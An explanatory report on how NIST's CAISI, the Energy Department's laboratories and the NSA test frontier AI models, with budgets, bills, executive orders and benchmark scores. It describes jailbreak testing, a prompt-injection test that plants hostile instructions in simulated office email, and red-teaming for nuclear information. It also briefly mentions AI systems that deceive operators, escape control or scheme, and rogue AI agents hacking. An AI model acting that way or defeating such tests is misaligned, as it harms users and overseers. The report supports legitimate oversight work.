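# Which US agency should lead the testing of frontier AI models: NIST, the Energy Department or the defense agencies

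## Testing at NIST: from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of them. Several parts of the US government test these models for abilities that could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, but no statute designates a lead agency. The candidates are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency; the Energy Department, some of whose national laboratories do classified work on nuclear weapons; and the defense agencies, above all the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's code-breaking, eavesdropping and hacking arm.

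NIST's claim to lead testing rests on a small office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISI in June 2025, under President Trump. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published work carries the older name.

### What a pre-deployment evaluation is

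A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its public release. To measure capability, testers set the model tasks with checkable outcomes, such as breaking into a practice network, and record how far it gets. To measure safeguards, they make harmful requests, first plainly and then with "jailbreaks" (prompts written to defeat a model's refusals), and count how often the model complies. Testing before release matters because the developer can still retrain the model, add filters or hold it back. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, nobody can recall it.

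Developers run such tests themselves, but a government has at least two reasons to repeat them. First, a company cannot easily judge whether an answer about weapon design reveals something dangerous, because the people who know what is classified hold security clearances and mostly work for the government or its contractors. Second, government tests are independent of the developer. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that competition keeps companies from sharing much of what they know about their models with officials, and that the briefings officials do get are rare and sanitized.

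Public tests also become less reliable as developers train on them or similar material. Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI made this point in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), arguing that governments need tests no model has seen. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives an example. The Chinese company Z.ai placed its new model's coding ability between those of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test.

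### The Biden-era division of labor

The institute grew out of Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 it signed its first memoranda of understanding, with OpenAI and Anthropic, though no law required either company to sign. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

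Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 then divided the testing among agencies. It made the institute at NIST the companies' main contact in government for voluntary testing. The NSA would run classified tests of whether a model could aid cyberattacks, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological risks. Companies would thus deal mainly with one civilian office, while the agencies that held the relevant classified information would run the tests that required it.

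In November 2024, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force to connect these agencies. In a March briefing to its outside advisers, NIST (2026) listed CAISI as the chair and the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health as the other members. The members share expertise for joint evaluations, and CAISI passes findings to the national security agencies for their own use.

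### What the renamings changed

Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but the institute survived. Congress had never passed a law establishing the institute or its duties, so the new administration could reshape it by announcement, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did that June. At the time, Lutnick said of earlier rules, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

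The office's work changed less than the rhetoric about it. Days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that used a different name but left the office's responsibilities largely unchanged. The final name dropped "safety". The center stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that month, and remained industry's main point of contact for testing. It also kept the voluntary agreements and continued to chair TRAINS.

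The emphasis did change. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The center must also test foreign models for hidden backdoors and guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. Its own national security evaluations of developers' models are limited to unclassified ones, which keeps the 2024 division of labor largely intact. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added further tasks, though IFP points out that the plan's recommendations do not bind agencies.

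The center remains at NIST, and its 2026 renaming seems to have been a matter of vocabulary. Trump had ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence", and Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, used internal documents to trace the order's effects on the space agency. NIST also retitled its general AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which shows an edit date of September 30, 2026.

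### How a CAISI test runs

CAISI tests companies' models under agreements that the companies are free to refuse. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI, and by then it had also updated its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described the deals as a sharp turn for an administration that had put speed first. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* put the center's total so far at more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, but did not give separate figures for tests before and after release.

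Under the memoranda, the company then gives CAISI privileged access to a model before and after release, and waives its terms of service so that testers may try to jailbreak the model. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about whether a model could write an attack program if it refuses to write one.

AI models can have two layers of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the model, and system-level safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the capabilities of the American comparison models with the system-level safeguards disabled and the model-level ones still active. The scores may therefore understate what the same models could do with every refusal trained out.

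CAISI's own staff run many of the tests, and evaluators from other agencies may join them. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Outside groups help build the test material. Scale AI, for example, worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject. According to FedScoop, Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered correctly roughly half the time, and the best scored about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

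CAISI shares its results with the developer in confidence, and the developer decides what to fix. This has produced some concrete gains. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI, which worked with the American and British institutes, credited the NIST side with insights into two previously unknown vulnerabilities. There is less evidence of recent gains. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis in the AI policy publication Transformer, compared the documents that accompanied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The documents listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found and none from CAISI. This is an imperfect measure because companies choose which findings to publish, but outsiders have few others.

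### What the published evaluations measured

Most of the model evaluations that CAISI has published since 2025 concern Chinese models, which the center can download and run on its own servers without permission. CAISI tests these models after their release, so the evaluations differ from its confidential work on American models, but they show its methods in detail and include scores for American models for comparison. Transformer reported that the administration halted CAISI's public model assessments in June 2026, but NIST's list of the center's publications includes reports on Chinese models from July and later.

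The GLM-5.2 report, dated July 8, 2026, covers an open-weight model that Z.ai had released three weeks earlier. One of its main tests, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model receives a flawed version of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score is based on 16 possible achievements, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. In PortBench, CAISI's own private test, the model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language, and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works.

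| Test (score in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (browser attacks) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (private software test) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software test) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

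The four models score nearly the same on the science questions but far apart on the cyber tests and the private software test, so the science scores alone would make it look as if the Chinese model had caught up. A different American model came first on each of the two cyber tests, which is a good reason to run more than one. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

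CAISI tested safeguards separately. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks that stated no criminal purpose. In another test, CAISI planted hostile instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office to see whether they would hijack a model working as an assistant. None of the publicly known attacks in this test succeeded against GLM-5.2.

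Two weeks later CAISI and the UK institute published a joint test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days before its weights were due for release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench it never ran arbitrary code, which the strongest models did on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

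The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A complete run is therefore evidence that a model can take over a small, poorly defended network once it is inside, but much weaker evidence that it could take over the network of a bank or a ministry.

### Money and staff

CAISI does all this on a very small budget. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2026. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects, lent it another $10 million, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. IFP and Transformer both put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, which is the appropriation plus half the loan.

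Comparisons with Britain differ because they use different totals for CAISI's funding. Transformer counts the loan and puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, counts only the $10 million a year and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both ratios imply roughly the same British budget, since six times $15 million (with the loan) is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million. The $10 million figure is the better guide to CAISI's regular income because the loan covered only two years.

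The UK institute also has more than three times CAISI's staff, by Transformer's count. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the center spent nothing on computing or outside contracts. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, a request it prepared before Anthropic's Mythos Preview caused alarm about AI and hacking.

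A small staff can still do good work. Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. But a small team can test only a few models at a time, because each new model needs fresh tests, and testers have to read long records of a model's work to tell whether a failure came from a lack of ability or a faulty test.

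### A result that nobody must act on

More money would not solve a deeper problem, which is that no company has to submit a model to CAISI, or change or delay a model because of what CAISI finds. Other federal agencies can also ignore the results.

The events of June 2026 showed how little the tests could influence government decisions. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models with strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic took them offline. CAISI, which is part of the same department, appears to have tested one of the models only days before, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Yet Transformer attributes the decision to a contest for influence among people with access to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury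 Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI played just as minor a role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

This account depends partly on unnamed sources, and CAISI's findings may have shaped the argument out of public view. But the case shows that the government could stop a model, and that its power to do so came from export law and presidential politics. Nothing tied the use of that power to a test result, so a company in Anthropic's position could not have known in advance which finding would lead to a suspension or which repair would end it.

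Trump set up a voluntary testing system in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. CAISI has since had some part in it, but other agencies are mainly responsible for the system's classified cyber tests.

### Directors and the White House

The center has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and replaced Burns within days. Transformer reports that the White House forced Burns out after four days in the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. But according to the department's account in Mitchell's report, Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department decided on someone else.

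Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned as the center's director in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that a new director would follow within weeks (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director and still held the role in early November.

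Meanwhile the White House was becoming more involved with the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to that report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center, and a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Formally, the center was still part of NIST.

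Critics quoted in the ABC News story fear that political staff could soften or bury findings to suit the AI industry. Others see a chance for CAISI to gain more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos and Fable episode lends some support to the hopeful view, because the decisions were made in the White House and CAISI's testers were far removed from them. The money is less certain, since Congress sets the appropriation.

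The worry about independence is harder to answer. An informal reporting line leaves no public record of who asked for a change to a finding, and CAISI has no permanent director to resist such a request and no statute to protect staff who refuse it. Closer access could give CAISI's tests more influence with the president's advisers, but it could also give everyone else less reason to trust the tests.

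## Testing at the Energy Department and its national laboratories

Unlike CAISI, the Energy Department has a large technical staff, computers approved for classified work, and people who know how to build nuclear weapons. It runs 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bomb. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing a frontier model in 2024. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to require the department to test all the models trained with the most computing power for nearly every kind of risk.

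### The case for the laboratories

The laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill from Senator Joe Manchin. The bill, which never became law, made an early case for giving the department a leading role in government AI work. Its findings cited the department's long record of building the country's top supercomputers. The version reported from committee also described NNSA's classified computing, which helps sustain the nuclear stockpile.

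The 40,000 figure is a poor guide to how many people could test a language model, since it includes everyone from particle physicists to battery chemists. The better argument is that NNSA's specialists have the clearances and knowledge to judge a model's advice on weapon design.

The laboratories also have experience with commercial models. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. A laboratory that can run a company's model on its own machine has solved one practical problem of classified testing. But the agreement was for using the models, not testing them for dangers. Engineers also used AI to help design NNSA's experimental flight vehicle Aires Tide (NNSA, 2026), but that too was use rather than testing.

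### What NNSA and the laboratories have tested

In April 2024, NNSA staff began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed no frontier model had been placed in one before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

After a year of this "red-teaming", in which testers act as attackers, NNSA and Anthropic began building a safeguard. According to Anthropic, NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about making a weapon from one about reactors, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much like a spam filter labels email. Because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its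 users' data, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts and NNSA checked the labels.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so the test was a better check for missed threats than for false alarms. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign, and a classifier that wrongly flags 2 percent of benign conversations would still have a one-in-five chance of flagging none of them.

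When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, it wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, had to clear them. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running.

This is good evidence that government testers can help a company build a working safeguard. Anthropic's account includes scores for the classifier but none for the year of red-teaming, so it does not show how dangerous the models were.

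The partnership was also vulnerable to politics. In early 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. An NNSA spokesperson then said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's products (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

Los Alamos National Laboratory has worked with OpenAI on biological risks. OpenAI announced a study of whether GPT-4o, a model that could process images and speech, could help people with physical laboratory work. A new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group at Los Alamos would lead the study. According to the laboratory, experts would carry out a harmless procedure and fix problems along the way, and the team would measure how much the model improved their work.

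Los Alamos later reported that nonexperts, guided by an AI model in a real laboratory, learned to engineer *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin and then to purify the insulin. Most tests of chemical or biological knowledge ask the model questions, but this study examined what a person could do with the answers, which is closer to the actual danger. Los Alamos paid for the study from its internal research fund, so it does not show that the department has a budget for testing every new model this way.

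### The Genesis Mission

The department's biggest AI program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Energy Secretary to build a platform that combines the laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order gave the department 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific challenge.

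The order does not require the department to test commercial models. Its section titled "Evaluation and Reporting" calls for annual reports on the platform itself, on topics such as its users, partnerships and scientific results. Another section directs the department to draw up standard agreements for sharing models with outside partners. These agreements could bring a frontier model into a laboratory, but for research rather than testing.

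Trump's later order on model testing, Executive Order 14409, gives the work to several named agencies but not to the Energy Department (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order does allow coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate".

By late November 2026, Genesis had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). Its partners had committed $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing, and its first AI supercomputer, Lux, was running. In October the department awarded $159 million to 12 of the larger projects. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes work on fusion, enzymes, geothermal energy and particle accelerators. A further $96 million went to early-career researchers, according to Graham's *Energy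 debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). The money is for using AI in science, so it is a poor measure of what the department could spend on testing.

Genesis also has no statute of its own. Darío Gil, the under secretary leading it, said in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the mission would need a bipartisan law and more research money to last.

### What the Risk Evaluation Act would require

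Senators Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would require the Energy Department to test frontier AI models, which Genesis does not.

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A data center performing 10¹⁹ operations a second would take about 116 days to do that many. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The bill's duties apply to anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, including a company only taking steps to begin training.

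Each developer would have to take part in the department's evaluation program and, on request, hand over materials the program needs, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. With the weights and the code to run them, the department could test or alter the model without the company's help. CAISI has no legal power to require developers to take part or hand over these materials.

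A developer that failed to meet these duties could not deploy its system. The bill defines deployment as providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, so it covers open-weight releases and seems to cover private previews for selected customers. The fine for violating either the duties or the deployment ban would be at least $1 million a day.

Suppose the department asks for the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the company refuses for 30 days. It would owe at least $30 million even if it did not release the model, because the refusal is itself a violation. If it also sold access during those 30 days, it would be breaking the ban too. The bill does not specify whether the two fines would be added together, for a minimum of $60 million, and it sets no maximum. A company expecting large profits from an early release might decide that $30 million was worth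 paying.

If the company cooperates fully and the tests show that its model could help an amateur sabotage a power grid, the department would have to give it a report on the risk and could recommend ways to contain it. The company could still release the model, because avoiding the ban requires taking part in the program, not passing the tests.

The bill does not explicitly require developers to finish testing, let alone get approval, before releasing a model. But it leaves "participate" undefined, so the department might be able to delay a release by insisting on more tests or material. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* made the bill sound closer to a system of approval, saying that developers would have to submit models for testing before putting them on the market.

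The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program. Its classified tests would have to include attacks by red teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals or foreign agents. The program would study risks including weaponization, threats to critical infrastructure, AI systems that deceive their operators or escape their control, and "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

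Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight that covers licensing and the monitoring of AI hardware, and update it every year. If the department used the full 90 days to set up the program, it would have 270 days to gather evidence for the plan. The program would also prepare options, including nationalization, in case AI seemed likely to surpass people at most tasks and escape their control. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

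The bill authorizes no money for the program. The department could request funding in the 360-day plan, but by then it would already have had to hire testers and run the program for most of a year. CAISI has struggled to do a narrower job on about $15 million a year.

### Objections to the department as tester

Under the bill, the department would test products it also promotes and uses. Genesis is meant to double the productivity of American science within a decade, and it relies on partners for AI tools. A damaging report on a partner's model could set back the department's research. In 1974 Congress dealt with a similar conflict by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Energy Department later inherited the commission's research and weapons work.

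One reply is that the department would only test and report, and Congress would decide whether to license or ban models. The bill also calls for independent assessments and blind tests, though only "to the extent feasible". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the NSA's power under Executive Order 14409 both to set a testing standard and to decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers working for the Defense Department act as outside assessors, since they do not depend on AI developers for money. The Energy Department could also use such assessors as a stronger outside check. Its own laboratories would be less convincing as assessors when they have partnerships with the companies under review.

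The department is also far removed from most commercial uses of AI. Its warhead experts have no special knowledge of wages or civil liberties, yet the bill would require the department to study both. Blumenthal argues in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* that some federal body should watch for all of these threats. The department could hire economists and civil liberties lawyers, but so could any other agency. Other agencies would find its nuclear weapons expertise hardest to copy, but a model's advice on building such weapons is of limited use to someone who cannot get plutonium or enriched uranium.

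Secrecy is harder to avoid because publishing a test of a model's nuclear knowledge could reveal the information the test was meant to protect. But secrecy prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in the tests. The bill would send reports to the companies and Congress but would not require a public version. NNSA's work with Anthropic suggests a compromise in which the tests stay secret while the government shares enough information for companies to build safeguards, though this would do less to help the public judge the tests.

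The bill requires only that the program exist within 90 days. That looks too short for serious testing, since NNSA spent a year red-teaming one company's models for one type of risk before work on the classifier began. Setting up the program in that time is more realistic, especially if NNSA's staff form its core. But the companies' duties have no separate start date, so a developer that wants to release a model in the first few weeks might have to take part in a program that does not yet exist.

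A company that learns to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing could drop below the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and out of the program. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold could also bring in many models that are no longer near the frontier. Compute is a reasonable first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. But requiring a new act of Congress to change the threshold would make it slow to correct.

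### The push for a vote and the ATOMIC Act

The Risk Evaluation Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill tracker LegisLetter, on its page *S. 2938*, showed no further action as of June 2026. That September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risks from AI, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. They meant the original 2025 bill, since the report by Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, links to its text. In their letter, the senators cited recent hacking by groups of rogue AI agents and argued, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

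House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

A House bill would give the department a smaller testing role. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, in July 2026. The bill would set up a program under NNSA to test advanced models for nuclear risks at the national laboratories. Like the Senate bill's program, this one would last seven years and report to Congress annually.

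According to Deseret News (2026), the ATOMIC Act defines an "AI nuclear incident" to include help with acquiring a nuclear weapon and the release of Restricted Data, the legal term for secret information about nuclear weapons and materials. The definition also covers loss of control over nuclear facilities, interference by terrorists or foreign adversaries, and scheming by AI systems in connection with nuclear weapons or materials. This definition would keep NNSA close to its expertise but leave most cyber and biological testing to other agencies.

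Accounts differ on which companies the ATOMIC Act covers. *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, says the bill applies only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. Deseret News says a very large training run could also qualify a developer. The difference matters for a company that trains a powerful model but has invested less than $2 billion.

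Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told the newspaper that testing the largest developers would in effect test many smaller ones, because smaller companies often train on the larger models' answers. That may hold for some capabilities, but a model trained on another's answers may not have the same safeguards. Caprio also described the bill as research, saying, "That's not putting guardrails on it." Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they become law first.

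## Testing by the NSA and the Defense Department

Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the NSA's director decides which AI models are good enough at hacking to warrant government testing before release. Neither CAISI nor the Energy Department has this power. The order followed a month of fighting inside the administration over whether the intelligence agencies or the Commerce Department should lead.

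### The May 2026 dispute

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross's office, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, proposed a large center for evaluating new models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies. Commerce Department officials resisted. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported the split in the Washington Post article *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, citing anonymous sources, one of whom called it a "knife fight". Almost everything outsiders know about the two sides' arguments comes from such sources.

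According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Commerce officials argued that companies would stop volunteering their models if intelligence agencies did the testing, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. They could also point out that CAISI already had a working evaluation system and the staff to run it. National security officials thought a civilian standards agency should not be judging a model that could hack as well as Mythos. Zakrzewski and colleagues reported that some people in the intelligence community wanted to make testing mandatory.

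Two unnamed sources told Axios that Cairncross's office was discussing a requirement that the Defense Department lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments (Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026)). The signed order does not include this requirement.

CAISI announced its new agreements with AI companies on NIST's website on May 5, and by the end of that week the page was gone. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found an error message in its place and later a link to the center's main page. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House answered Reuters' request for an explanation. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, reports that the Post's sources blamed "sensitivity" at the White House. There is no sign that the agreements lapsed.

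On May 21, Trump called off the signing of an executive order hours before the ceremony, saying that parts of it might make the country lose its lead over China. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, while the order he signed 12 days later allows up to 30. David Sacks, who had reportedly led the opposition, called the cut a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026).

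The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared the two texts and found only one other notable change, the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. The draft had already listed NIST's director, so both versions gave NIST a consulting role but not the lead.

Cairncross did not win outright either. The order gives responsibility for the testing system to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They consult Cairncross's office, among others. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worried about what Mythos could do to banks. By mid-June, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and White House allies thought Cairncross was moving too slowly, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. A White House spokeswoman said the two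 were working closely together.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the three agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for companies.

The benchmark is a process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies must also set a threshold on it, and a model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies and must consult the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Cairncross. NIST has a say in the design of the overall system, but the order does not require the director to consult it on this decision.

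The "determination" could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model passes it. Most commentators think it covers both, which would let the NSA's director set the threshold and then apply it.

A company can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government together choose these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early so they can strengthen their defenses.

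The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a company plans to give a model to banks and power companies on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1, the government could start testing on September 1, two months before the public release. Accounts that describe the order as a 30-day review before public release understate how early the government could see a model.

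A company can refuse to hand over its model but can't stop the NSA from labeling the model as covered, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quoted. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn why its model was covered. The order attaches no penalty to the label.

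Section 3 also says it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute to support it.

Ten days after the signing, however, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and did not release it publicly until July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps turned a voluntary program into de facto licensing. That fairly describes the pressure on companies, but the pressure did not come from the NSA's benchmark, which was not due until August. A company that turns down the NSA now has to consider that the Commerce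 Department might still stop its release.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will have. CAISI's budget, by contrast, is small but publicly known.

### What was in place after the deadline

On August 3 a White House official said the agencies had finished the framework on time, but would not disclose what it contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to unnamed sources in Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

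The White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which covers matters including confidentiality and the handling of companies' intellectual property. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed basic things that outsiders did not know, including which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could affect the UK institute, which also tests American models before release.

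One limit did become public. In August the White House told major developers that the program would not include open-weight models, and on the same day Cairncross said the administration wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)). Excluding these models is strange because testing before release matters most when nobody can recall a model afterwards. CAISI could still test them, but only for companies that have signed agreements with it.

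The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on August 27, "We want access to all the models", but did not say which companies were talking to the agency or whether any had given it an unreleased model (Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026)). By then, Google had said that it gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but not which agency tested it. So there is good evidence that the NSA had the authority and wanted the models, but none that it had completed a test under the new framework.

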